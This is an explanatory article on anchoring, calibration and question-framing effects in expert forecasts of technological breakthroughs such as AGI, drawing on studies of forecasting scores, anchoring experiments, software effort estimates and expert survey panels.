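# Anchoring and calibration in expert estimates of time until a technological breakthrough

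## What an estimate of time to a breakthrough says

A timeline estimate is a judgement of when people will first reach a technological goal, such as commercial fusion power or a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can. It may take the form of a date, a number of years, or probabilities for several dates. Because the goal is beyond present methods, nobody can work out the date from a schedule, so people who need an estimate usually ask experts. Two concepts from the study of judgement help in deciding how far to trust the experts' answers. Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to shift towards a number the person already has in mind. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

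The breakthrough that currently draws the most attention is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American policy research organisation RAND, describes who uses estimates of its arrival. Government officials use them to set national policy, investors to allocate capital, and heads of AI laboratories to plan research. Research funders and companies expecting changes in their workforce also have an interest. These users need different things from an estimate. The RAND team advise that security measures should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability would be far worse for a government than building testing facilities too early. Help for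 displaced workers can respond to measured effects on jobs, provided the means of delivering it already exist. In policy exercises held in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with their definition of AGI and how much lead time they believed they had.

Verbal labels are a poor substitute for numbers in these estimates because their meanings change. According to the essay *Broad Timelines*, before ChatGPT "short timelines" meant something like ten to twenty years. The label now refers to forecasts of under five years, and many people known for long timelines say ten or twenty years.

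### The curve over dates

A full timeline estimate is a curve. Let T be the unknown year in which a milestone, meaning a defined technical achievement, arrives. For every year t the forecaster gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by then:

F(t) = P(T ≤ t)

The curve starts near zero and can never fall, because a milestone that has arrived by 2040 has also arrived by 2041. It climbs towards 1 if the forecaster is sure that the milestone will come eventually. It levels off at 0.9 if the forecaster sees a 10% chance that the milestone never comes.

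Here are five points from the curve of an invented forecaster:

| Year t | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 | 2060 | 2090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(t) | 10% | 25% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

A reader can find the date for any probability by going across from that probability on the vertical axis to the curve, then down to the year. The 50% date is the median, 2045, and the forecaster thinks arrival by then is as likely as not. Statisticians call such dates quantiles. The 10% date, 2030, and the 90% date, 2090, bound an 80% interval, since the forecaster leaves a tenth of the probability before 2030 and a tenth after 2090. The chance of arrival between any two dates is the difference between the curve's values at those dates, so arrival between 2035 and 2045 has a 25% chance.

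The median alone, 2045, leaves out most of this information. The interval starts 15 years before the median and ends 45 years after it. The breakthrough is also more likely in any single year between 2030 and 2035 than in 2045, because the cumulative probability rises fastest in that period, at three percentage points a year.

How much two forecasts disagree can depend on which probability is compared. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reviews several forecasts. In February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave AGI on average a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In a 2023 survey of published AI researchers, the median answers were a 25% chance by the early 2030s and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% dates are 14 years apart, but the 25% dates differ by only a few years. The comparison is rough because the two groups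 answered at different times and used different definitions of AGI. Still, an official preparing for an early arrival would find much less disagreement between these forecasts than the 50% dates suggest.

### Calibration, accuracy, sharpness and coherence

Calibration applies to single probabilities and to intervals. For single probabilities, a forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), an early check of this kind from the US Weather Bureau, sorted 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain fell 7% of the time when the forecast was below 20%, but only half of the time when it was 80% or more. Rain was more frequent when the forecast probability was higher, so the forecaster had some skill, but the highest probabilities were much too high.

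A forecaster's intervals are well calibrated if they contain the outcome as often as the forecaster says they will. An 80% interval should contain it four times in five. A forecaster whose 80% intervals contain 99% of outcomes is also miscalibrated, because they are underconfident.

An estimate is accurate if it is close to what happened. If the invented forecaster's milestone arrives in 2045, the median was exactly right, possibly by luck. A well-calibrated forecaster facing a very uncertain question will spread the probability over many years, and the median may miss by decades even though the probabilities were sound.

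Sharpness is the narrowness of the estimate. It depends on the forecast alone, whereas calibration depends on forecasts and outcomes together. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows the difference with a simulation of 10,000 forecasting occasions. One simulated forecaster knows the current state of the weather each time and forecasts from it. Another ignores the current state and issues the same long-run distribution on every occasion. They are almost equally well calibrated, with 90% intervals that contain 90.0% and 90.7% of outcomes respectively, but the informed forecaster's intervals have an average width of 3.29 units, against 4.65 for the other. Good calibration is therefore not enough to show that a forecaster knows more about a case than the long-run average. The paper proposes making forecasts as sharp as possible subject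 to calibration. Calibration comes first because anyone can narrow an interval by choosing dates that are closer together.

Coherence concerns whether one person's answers fit together, and it can be checked without knowing any outcomes. Someone who gives a milestone a 30% chance by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2040 has made an error, whatever happens. So has someone who thinks an AI system is more likely to prove two particular theorems by 2030 than to prove the first of them. But estimates can be coherent and still implausible, as when someone is 98% sure of commercial fusion next year and 99% sure of it by the year after.

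### Scoring a forecast

Brier's paper also introduced the score that now bears his name. In its common form, the Brier score takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 70% chance by 2030:

it arrives in time: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09; it does not: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

The score for a set of forecasts is the average of the individual scores, and lower is better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

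Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs, and squaring the errors achieves this. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 for saying so and a worse score of 0.30 for claiming certainty, because the three misses in ten would each score a full point. Brier wrote that forecasters could not beat the system by forecasting only zeros and ones.

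Brier's original score adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the range of the common version. Ten actual forecasts scored 0.19 on this scale. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated for the period but would have scored 0.42. The lower score of the actual forecasts therefore reflects skill in distinguishing rainy occasions from dry ones.

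A version for the whole curve exists as well. The continuous ranked probability score, which Gneiting and colleagues use to rank forecasters, takes the squared error at every possible date and adds them up:

∫ (F(y) − 1{T ≤ y})² dy

The term 1{T ≤ y} is 0 for dates before the milestone arrives and 1 from then on. For a timeline estimate, the score is in years. If a forecaster names a single date with no spread, the score is the number of years between that date and the actual one, so a prediction of 2045 for a milestone that arrives in 2035 scores 10.

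### Twenty milestones and one breakthrough

A hypothetical forecaster gives 80% intervals for the arrival dates of 20 milestones. Years later, all 20 have arrived, and 9 of the dates (45%) fall inside their intervals. With good calibration, about 16 would have fallen inside.

If the intervals were well calibrated and the milestones independent of one another, the chance of getting 9 or fewer hits through bad luck would be about 1 in 1,800. But the milestones may not be independent. One unexpected advance may bring all twenty milestones in a field early, in which case they count as fewer than 20 separate tests. The result would still be a strong reason to distrust this forecaster's next 80% interval, though not as strong as a 1 in 1,800 chance would be.

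The direction of the misses matters as well. If six of the eleven came before their intervals began and five after they ended, the intervals were too narrow. If all eleven came early, the main problem is that the forecaster's curves are too late, and shifting them earlier would help more than widening them.

The invented record is realistic. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the American stock market from senior finance executives, in 40 quarterly surveys between 2001 and 2011. The questionnaire avoided technical terms. Each executive gave a return so low that there was "a 1-in-10 chance" of the actual return being lower, and a high figure chosen in the same way, which together make an 80% interval. The market's return over the following year fell inside the interval only 36.3% of the time. Even in the calmest quarters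 the share was 59%. The intervals spanned 14.5 percentage points on average, whereas the historical distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of yearly returns was 42.2. Here too the evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because they all cover the same 40 overlapping one-year periods. But the width comparison does not depend on those particular years, and it also suggests that the intervals were too narrow.

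Ben-David and colleagues distinguish this fault, which they call overprecision, from optimism, which is setting the expected value too high. An executive can be pessimistic about the market and still be far too sure of their forecast. Similarly, a researcher who expects AGI in 2080 can be as overconfident as one who expects it in 2028.

If the forecaster had given an interval for only one breakthrough and the date fell outside it, that would be weak evidence of poor calibration, since well-calibrated 80% intervals miss one time in five. A single miss is 2.75 times as likely from a forecaster whose 80% intervals catch 45% of outcomes as from one whose intervals catch 80%. A single hit is about 1.8 times as likely from the well-calibrated forecaster. The record of 9 hits in 20 is roughly 380 times as likely from the poorly calibrated one, if the milestones are independent.

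A real disagreement shows the same limit. In the discussion *AI Timelines*, three forecasters who had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the question estimated how long it would take until AI could automate 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Ajeya Cotra's 13 and Ege Erdil's 40. If the answer turns out to be 13 years, Cotra's median will have been accurate, but that won't prove the other two wrong, because Kokotajlo gave half his probability to dates more than 4 years away and Erdil gave half of his to dates less than 40 years away. Comparing how much probability each forecaster gave to the years around the outcome would show who did best on this question, but not whose probabilities to trust on the next one.

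### Three different faults

Different errors in an estimate can look alike but need different remedies. Suppose an expert says that AI will do all of a radiologist's work by 2040.

An irrelevant number may influence the date an expert gives. For example, a questionnaire designer might pick 2035 at random and first ask whether the breakthrough will come before or after that year. The expert may then start from 2035 and adjust too little. An experimenter can test for this anchoring by giving two randomly chosen groups different starting numbers and comparing their answers.

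The form of the question may instead have produced the date. An expert asked for the chance of the event by 2040 might give an answer that implies a much later median than the year the same expert would give if asked for it directly. This is a framing effect, in which answers change with the wording or format of a question that is logically the same. According to Sarma and colleagues, such effects can shift AGI estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition of AGI stays the same. Two random groups, one for each form of the question, are also enough to test for this effect.

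The remaining problem is that experts may be more confident than the record supports. An expert who has not seen an irrelevant number, and who gives the same median however the question is worded, may still be 80% sure of a range of years that deserves 40% confidence. Better wording alone would not reveal this, and neither would comparing groups of experts, since all of them may be overconfident. The only direct test is to compare estimates with outcomes, and there are none yet for general AI.

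## Anchoring on numbers already in mind

The best-known experiment on anchoring used a rigged wheel of fortune. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, had people spin the wheel, which always stopped at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries among the members of the United Nations was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% among people whose wheel stopped at 65. They believed the wheel was random, so they had no reason to think its number had anything to do with the UN. (The "biological anchors" of AI forecasting are something else: deliberate comparisons between computers and living brains.)

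Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, made such results comparable across questions. They first collected estimates from a calibration group that saw no anchor. They then set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of those estimates and the high anchor at the 85th, so both were numbers that some people would have given unprompted. The size of the effect is the anchoring index:

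index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. For the UN question, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. Jacowitz and Kahneman found a stronger effect when they asked about the length of the Mississippi. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* reports that their anchors of 70 and 2,000 miles led to median estimates of 300 and 1,500 miles, which gives an index of 0.62.

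The index also has a reading as a weight. Suppose everyone mixes their own estimate with the anchor in the same proportion:

answer = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × anchor

If two randomly assigned groups have the same distribution of private estimates, their medians will differ by w, the weight given to the anchor, times the gap between the anchors, so the index equals w. On this reading, participants in the wheel experiment gave 36% weight to a number that was irrelevant to the question.

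The effect has held up in larger samples. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, retested 13 psychological findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them American. Anchoring was among the ten that replicated consistently. The team used four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, including the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, with a slightly different procedure. Participants received the anchor as a piece of information before estimating, whereas the original study asked its participants to compare the quantity with the anchor. The replication is therefore stronger evidence that people rely on numbers they are given than that they rely on numbers they know to be random.

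### Why a number pulls an estimate

Psychologists disagree about what causes anchoring. The oldest explanation is insufficient adjustment, in which a person starts at the anchor, moves away from it in steps and stops at the first value that seems plausible. Someone who finds any year from 2040 to 2080 plausible for a breakthrough would stop at 2040 if they started from 2030, and at 2080 if they started from 2100.

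Another explanation is selective recall, which researchers call selective accessibility. A person who considers whether the breakthrough could come by 2030 thinks of recent successes, and a person who considers 2100 thinks of old disappointments. Each then estimates from a one-sided sample of what they know.

People may also take the number as information. In conversation, someone who asks "Will it take more than a month?" usually has a reason for saying a month. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) argues that a reluctance to give extreme answers is one cause. Another proposal is scale distortion, in which the anchor changes how large other numbers feel.

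All of these processes would leave the final estimate too close to the anchor, so experimenters cannot distinguish them from estimates alone. They have to vary something that should change the effect under one explanation but not the others. If people stop adjusting too soon, hurrying them should leave their estimates even closer to the anchor. If the anchor biases recall, it should change which facts come to mind, and asking people for reasons against the anchor should reduce the effect. If people treat the anchor as information, they should ignore it when they know it comes from the spin of a wheel or from someone ignorant of the subject.

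Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested the prediction about hurrying. They wrote the adjustment account as a formula in which a person takes steps of a fixed size, with a pause between steps, up to some maximum number:

distance from anchor after time t = (number of pauses completed by t) × (step size)

If people adjust away from an anchor in steps, a time limit that stops them before they finish should leave them nearer the anchor. The team tested this in four studies with 898 people in total, and registered their hypotheses beforehand. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint that was half or twice the true length. Some had two minutes for the whole list, and the others had no limit. Estimates were 1,567 km longer on average after high hints than after low ones, for rivers of the same average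 length, but the difference was not significantly larger in the hurried group. In another study, 368 people answered general-knowledge questions after seeing what they were told was another participant's answer. Those with a limit of seven seconds were no more anchored than those without one. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.09.

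Röseler and colleagues conclude that researchers should discard the current version of the adjustment model, but their case has some gaps. The model does not specify whether a step takes milliseconds or minutes, so a defender can always say that the time limits were wrong. In the river study, the hurried participants finished in less than half the time but did not report feeling more pressed. Röseler and colleagues still favour some kind of adjustment, perhaps one in which people move back and forth instead of only away from the anchor. They also found that anchoring vanished when people answered on a visual scale or chose between two options. A survey that asks an expert to write down a year is closer to the open numeric questions, where the effect was strong.

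Selective recall is also disputed. Röseler and colleagues say earlier experiments have falsified it, but *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring*, which draws on eye measurements as well as final answers, argues that both insufficient adjustment and selective recall play a role.

The information account is also incomplete, because it does not explain the effect of the wheel. Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, describe two studies in which the source of the anchor admitted to knowing nothing. In one, the instructions included a guess of "about two months" from someone who confessed to having no experience with software projects. In the other, a customer with no competence in predicting development time stated an expectation. Both strongly affected the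 software professionals who read them. When asked, the professionals in the customer study denied having been influenced or said that the influence was slight.

Anchoring may have more than one cause, and Shepperd and colleagues think it does. Röseler's results suggest that giving survey respondents more time to think is unlikely to remove the effect, and the professionals' denials suggest that asking experts whether a number swayed them will not detect it. Under any of these explanations, survey designers could prevent the effect by withholding the number until the experts have answered.

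### Estimates of how long work will take

In *Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation*, Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2019) report an experiment on estimates of duration, which are closer to timeline estimates than percentages or river lengths are. Participants did a dull but familiar task on a computer, marking statements that compared two numbers between 10 and 99 as true or false until they had 400 correct answers. Before starting, they estimated how long this would take. They made the estimate and did the task three times.

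The experimenters randomly assigned the 93 participants to three groups. Before the first round only, they asked one group whether the task would take more or less than 3 minutes and another whether it would take more or less than 20. They asked the control group neither question. They paid participants up to 4.50 Australian dollars for accuracy, deducting 5 cents for every second of error, and also paid them for speed. They hid all clocks and never told participants how long a round had taken, because planners in companies often do not find out either.

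The median estimates, in seconds, were as follows. The last column applies the anchoring index to them.

| Round | Anchor of 3 minutes | No anchor | Anchor of 20 minutes | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 330 | 480 | 890 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 345 | 600 | 870 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 420 | 550 | 780 | 0.35 |

The anchors changed participants' estimates but not how long they took to do the task. The median time in all three groups was between 683 and 728 seconds in the first round and had fallen to between 571 and 617 by the third. Although the anchoring question was asked only once, the groups' estimates still differed after participants had done the task twice. By the third round, the low-anchor group's estimates no longer differed significantly from the control group's, but the high-anchor group's still did. Lorko and colleagues warn against reading much into this asymmetry, since nobody can estimate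 less than zero seconds but there is no upper limit.

The anchors also shifted participants' memory of the task. After the last round, the experimenters asked how long the task had just taken, and the median answers were 360, 590 and 735 seconds, in the same order as the anchors. (This excludes ten answers of 30 seconds or less, which probably came from people who misread the question.) Repeating a task is therefore a poor way to correct forecasts if people's memory of how long it took is biased towards the same anchor. Lorko and colleagues expect that telling people their actual times would eliminate the effect, but they did not test this. Experts on general AI cannot get that kind of feedback before general AI arrives.

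The index also measures only how far an anchor moved people's estimates, not whether it made them more accurate. In the first round, the control group's median estimate was 225 seconds below its median time, while the high-anchor group's was 162 seconds above. People who saw no anchor were too optimistic, and the high anchor happened to counteract that.

Lorko and colleagues also report what they call self-anchoring in the control group. They split its 27 members by their first estimate. The lower half had median estimates of 330, 430 and 420 seconds over the three rounds, and the upper half 800, 810 and 710, although the two halves worked at about the same speed. In their interpretation, each person's first guess became the anchor for the next. That may be right, but the evidence is much weaker than for the planted anchors, because nobody assigned these first guesses at random. People who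 generally think that tasks take a long time would give high estimates in every round even if they had forgotten their earlier answers.

### Professionals and the attempt to train them

Anchoring is not limited to students in a laboratory. A series of experiments also shows large effects on software developers, who estimate working time as part of their job. Science Norway's *This makes us miss the mark in completion time* describes this doctoral research by the psychologist Erik Løhre, which involved 381 professionals. Developers who were first asked whether a library system would take less than ten hours to build estimated about 30 hours, compared with about 60 in a control group. When developers were asked whether a different application would take less than a thousand hours, nearly all agreed that it would, and their average estimate was then 160 hours, four times the control group's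 40.

A number can anchor an estimate even when it isn't suggested as an answer. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik asked one group of professionals how much effort a small web system would require, and the median was 220 work-hours. Another group first estimated how much of the system a team could finish in 30 hours, and then how much effort the rest would take. Their median total was 85 hours. A repeat with other professionals gave 200 and 120 hours, but that difference was not statistically significant. The 30 hours was only a working week's allowance, yet it seems to have lowered estimates for the whole project. A survey question that names a year may similarly anchor forecasts of a breakthrough.

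These effects may be smaller outside the laboratory. *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates* (Aranda, 2011) reviews an experiment in which Magne Jørgensen and Stein Grimstad paid 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the same five projects. Misleading information affected these companies much less than it had affected participants in similar laboratory studies. A company preparing a paid estimate has more information to work from than a volunteer with only ten minutes, and an expert filling in a long questionnaire about AI is probably closer to the volunteer.

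Knowledge of the subject also helps. Clausen and Welsh (2018), in *Multiple anchors and the MOLE*, asked 62 people whether a team's score in a coming Australian football match would be above or below a number between 20 and 300, then had them forecast the score. The forecasts correlated with these numbers at 0.27. People who played or watched the game more were less affected (engagement with the sport and susceptibility to the anchor correlated at −0.46). The correlation of forecasts with anchors fell to 0.02 when participants used a computer tool that showed them ten pairs of random numbers and asked each time which was nearer to the true score. The tool diluted the anchor with many other numbers but added no knowledge of football, and its forecasts were no more accurate. They missed by 46 points on average, compared with 40 for the direct forecasts.

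Shepperd and colleagues tried to reduce the effect by teaching people about it. They asked about productivity rather than duration. Developers said either whether they had written more than 1 line of code per hour on their last project or whether they had written fewer than 200, and then estimated the actual figure. Of the 410 participants, 118 had just attended a two-to-three-hour workshop on biases in judgement, including anchoring. The main comparison covers 272 people because it excludes three countries where typical answers were unusually high or low.

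Without the workshop, the median estimates were 10 lines per hour after the low anchor and 100 after the high one. With the workshop, they were 10 and 30, and the anchoring index fell from 0.45 to 0.10. That is a striking change for an afternoon's teaching, and larger than most earlier attempts achieved. Shepperd and colleagues note that making people more aware of bias usually has a moderate effect at best.

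The workshop may have reduced anchoring less than these results suggest. The researchers did not assign developers to it at random, and they took the group who had no workshop from an earlier experiment. The workshop also covered over-optimism and overconfidence, so it may have made developers more modest about their productivity in general. That would greatly lower the answers given after the high anchor but hardly change those given after the low anchor, which were already near zero, and the results fit this pattern. Nobody knew the developers' true productivity, so the researchers could not tell whether the estimates became more accurate. They also measured the effect immediately after the workshop, and Shepperd and colleagues say that it may not last.

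### Reading a published date before answering

A number from a wheel of fortune clearly deserves no weight, but experts who estimate when general AI will arrive usually know other forecasters' estimates, which do contain information. In an example from Shepperd and colleagues, a technically competent project leader says that a task should take about 10 hours. Starting from 10 then saves effort and may improve the estimate.

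Suppose an expert who would have given 2070 as their median year for AGI reads the latest result from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the surveyed experts' median as 2050. The expert now answers 2060, halfway between the two. To an observer, this shift looks the same as an anchoring effect with an index of 0.5.

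Whether it is a bias depends on how much weight the published figure deserves. In the simplest case the two estimates have independent errors and neither tends to be too early or too late. The weight that makes the combined estimate most accurate is then:

w = (own typical error)² / ((own typical error)² + (published figure's typical error)²)

Suppose an expert's own estimate is 2070 and a panel's is 2050. If both typically miss by 20 years, the panel's estimate deserves a weight of 0.5, and the expert should answer 2060. If the panel typically misses by only 10 years, its estimate deserves a weight of 0.8, and the answer should be 2054. Staying at 2070 would then be a larger mistake than moving all the way to 2050. Harmful anchoring is the difference between the weight a person gives a number and the weight it deserves.

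Nobody can measure these typical errors for AGI, so the formula shows which factors matter but can't be used to calculate an exact adjustment. Still, it is hard to defend moving towards an estimate that answers a different question. The LEAP figure of 2050 is conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. A 50% chance by 2050 within that 80% is roughly a 40% chance overall. The conditional chance by 2065 was 75%, or about 60% overall, so the date by which AGI is as likely as not falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. An expert who treats 2050 as the panel's unconditional median is deferring to a view that the panel did not express. LEAP's definition also requires AGI to outperform strong professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, so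 an expert with a more modest system in mind has less reason to move.

Another error is counting the same evidence twice. Our expert may have reached 2070 only because they had already seen the panel's figure of 2050, which pulled them halfway from 2090. If they now move halfway again, to 2060, the panel's figure gets 75% of the total weight, although the expert has learned nothing new. This is easy to do in a small field where everyone reads the same few surveys.

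It can be sensible for each expert to defer to a published forecast, but this can make a survey of experts less informative. Suppose three experts would have said 2030, 2060 and 2090, but each moves halfway towards a published forecast of 2050. Their answers become 2040, 2055 and 2070, which shrinks the range from 60 years to 30. Readers may take this as growing agreement among independent experts, when it came from the forecast they all saw. The organiser would learn more by collecting the experts' own estimates before showing them the forecast.

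An experiment could separate deference from the effect of merely seeing a number. Researchers would show randomly chosen experts the year 2035 or 2055, and tell some that a computer had picked the year at random and others that it was the median of an expert survey. Suppose the median estimates were 2050 and 2054 with the random year, an index of 0.2, and 2045 and 2055 with the survey year, an index of 0.5. The 0.2 would be unjustifiable anchoring, and the other 0.3 would reflect trust in the survey, which might or might not be deserved. None of the experiments described so far involved AI, so we can't tell from them how large the effect on AGI dates is. The football study suggests that anchoring is strong where knowledge is limited, as it is for AGI. But an expert who has defended the same date for years may hardly react to a new number.

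### Giving nearly the same answer twice

Repeated surveys can appear to show experts anchoring on their own earlier answers. LEAP asked its panellists in mid-2025, and again in April and May 2026, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. They assigned probabilities to the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by impact. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 10 is a technology of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

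Nine months is a long time in AI, and self-anchoring would produce this kind of stability, but so would several other things. Panellists may have expected the progress that occurred and so had little to revise, or good news on one front may have offset bad news on another. One point is also a wide band on this scale. The experts' average forecast was 7.86 the first time and 8.06 the second, so a panellist could move most of the way from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century" and still count among the 74%. The share of experts whose single most likely level was "technology of the century" in fact rose from 38% to 53%.

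A stubborn forecaster and a well-informed one would both give stable answers, so the 74% can't be used to distinguish them. To do that, the organisers could randomly assign half of the panel to be reminded of their earlier forecasts just before being asked again, and ask the other half without a reminder. If the reminded half stayed closer to their old answers, the old number would be the cause. The organisers could also compare returning panellists with new ones recruited in the same way and answering for the first time in the same month. If the new panellists' forecasts were clearly higher, the earlier answers were probably keeping the returning panellists' forecasts down.

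## How units and answer scales change the answer

A survey's units and answer categories can shift an expert's estimate even when the survey doesn't suggest a year. Scale distortion, a proposed explanation of anchoring, describes one way this could happen. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon, who introduced the theory in 2012, argue that a number often changes how people use the answer scale without changing their impression of what they are estimating.

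Suppose two people imagine the same giraffe and estimate its weight in pounds, but one has just been thinking about a 20-pound animal. To that person 1,000 pounds sounds enormous, so they may settle on 700, even though both people imagine an equally heavy giraffe. In Frederick and Mochon's experiments, a number on one scale shifted later answers on that scale but not related judgements on similar scales. If the number had changed what people believed about the object, the related judgements should also have shifted. A later replication of the pounds result found a mean giraffe estimate of 1,131 pounds in the control group and 1,708 in a group that had first dealt with another figure in pounds, a modest standardised effect of 0.38.

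A time estimate can shift toward the estimate made just before it. One group of software professionals estimated a large task first and then gave a median of 195 hours for a medium-sized task, while another group estimated a small task first and gave a median of 95 hours for the same medium-sized task. Similarly, an expert who has just predicted several milestones a year or two away might predict an earlier date for AGI than one who has just predicted when a crewed mission to another star will happen.

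When an expert gives an earlier date for AGI on a different answer scale, people using the estimate need to know whether the expert's view has changed or only their use of the scale. If the expert now thinks AGI is easier to build, they should also be more likely to say it will arrive before commercial fusion power. If only their use of the scale has changed, the expected order should stay the same. A survey could test this by randomly assigning experts to different scales and asking each group for both the years and the order.

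Scale distortion can't explain all anchoring. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, anchors influenced estimates even after twelve intervening questions about other values on the same scale, while the number people considered just before the estimate had little effect. If each new number recalibrated the scale, the latest one should have mattered most. *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* reports four experiments in which an anchor on one scale affected a judgement on another. So switching from years to probabilities halfway through a questionnaire may not remove the influence of an earlier number.

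### Days, months and years

A unit can influence an estimate because it determines how large the numbers are. Most people feel that 365 days is longer than one year, an effect psychologists call numerosity. The size of the unit can also matter. *Years, Months, and Days versus 1, 12, and 365* (2011) gives the example of a delivery time that changes from 7 to 21 days, or from 1 to 3 weeks. Numerosity makes the change seem larger in days, but the paper also found the reverse effect, unitosity, in which the change seems larger in weeks because a week is a bigger unit.

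These two effects conflict when people judge a period that someone else has stated, but both should lower people's estimates of how long a job will take when they answer in small units. If 40 hours feels longer than five days, people will expect to finish more work in that time and so estimate fewer hours. A client who asks for an answer in hours also seems to have a small job in mind.

In *Unit effects in software project effort estimation*, Jørgensen (2016) tested how units affect estimates by 74 software professionals. Half estimated in work-hours and half in workdays, and those using workdays also said how many hours they counted as a day. Using workdays raised the estimate for a small task by a factor of about 2, with the work-hours group estimating 45 hours and the workdays group the equivalent of 88. For a larger task the factor was about 1.5, with estimates of 224 and 335 hours.

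An earlier paper, *The Effect of the Time Unit on Software Development Effort Estimates* (2015), describes a similar experiment with 22 project managers. The median estimate was 77 hours for those who answered in hours and 115 hours for those who answered in days, though the difference in means narrowly missed statistical significance. (The paper also describes a paper-folding experiment with ten people, but its printed averages contradict its conclusion.) Seven companies that built a slightly larger version of the software took a median of about 200 hours, so the estimates in days were probably more realistic. This doesn't show which unit is best for AGI forecasts, because nobody knows whether experts' dates for AGI tend to be too early or too late.

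Outside engineering, professional judgements about time are just as sensitive to the unit used. Trial judges who gave hypothetical offenders prison sentences in years chose 9.7 years on average, while those who sentenced the same offenders in months chose 66 months, or 5.5 years.

Units also affect how readers judge a forecast. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, found that consumers consider an estimate in finer units more precise and have more confidence in it. Consumers assume that a speaker who chooses days over years has a reason to. A forecast of AGI "in 120 months" may therefore sound better founded than one of "in ten years", even if the forecaster only converted years to months.

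### A date or a delay

"In what year will AGI arrive?" and "How many years will it be until AGI arrives?" have equivalent answers. *Anchoring on the "Here" and "Now" in Time and Distance Judgments* (2009) compared questions like "On what date...?" and "How many days until...?". When the length of the interval was uncertain, people asked for a number of units gave consistently lower estimates than people asked for an end point. If this holds for AGI, asking for a number of years will produce earlier arrival dates than asking for a year.

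The paper suggests that people who count units start from the present and add one unit at a time, stopping too soon. This would explain why larger units, which make each step longer, led to higher estimates, and why warning people about adjusting too little reduced the difference. The explanation is open to doubt, since Röseler and colleagues found no sign in their time-pressure experiments that people adjust in steps. But a survey designer needs to know only that the two questions give different answers.

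Dates can also make goals seem harder to reach. WashU's *Timing is everything* (2022) describes research by Robyn LeBoeuf in which people were more likely to think they could save enough for a holiday when the question gave a length of time than when it gave a date. LeBoeuf's explanation is that a date reminds people of the appointments in their own calendar, whereas a length of time, such as a month, seems empty. On this evidence, someone answering in December 2026 might give a higher probability for "within the next 14 years" than for "by the end of 2040". The effect may be weaker for AGI, because an expert forecasting what a whole field will achieve isn't thinking about fitting the work into their own schedule.

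### How long, or how much by then

A question can also fix the time and ask how much people will achieve in it. *From Origami to Software Development* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2012) reviews two relevant bodies of research, psychologists' work on how long people think tasks will take and engineers' work on estimates of effort. The general finding is that people become more optimistic when they have little time and much to do.

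The web-system experiment in the previous section, where the total fell from 220 hours to 85, is an example. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik also calculated the pace the professionals had assumed. Those who first estimated how much a team could finish in 30 hours allowed about 10 hours for each requirement in that first week and 13 for each of the rest, while those who estimated only the total allowed about 28. The short first period seems to have set an optimistic pace for the whole project. When students estimated how long they would need to read a 42-page chapter, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

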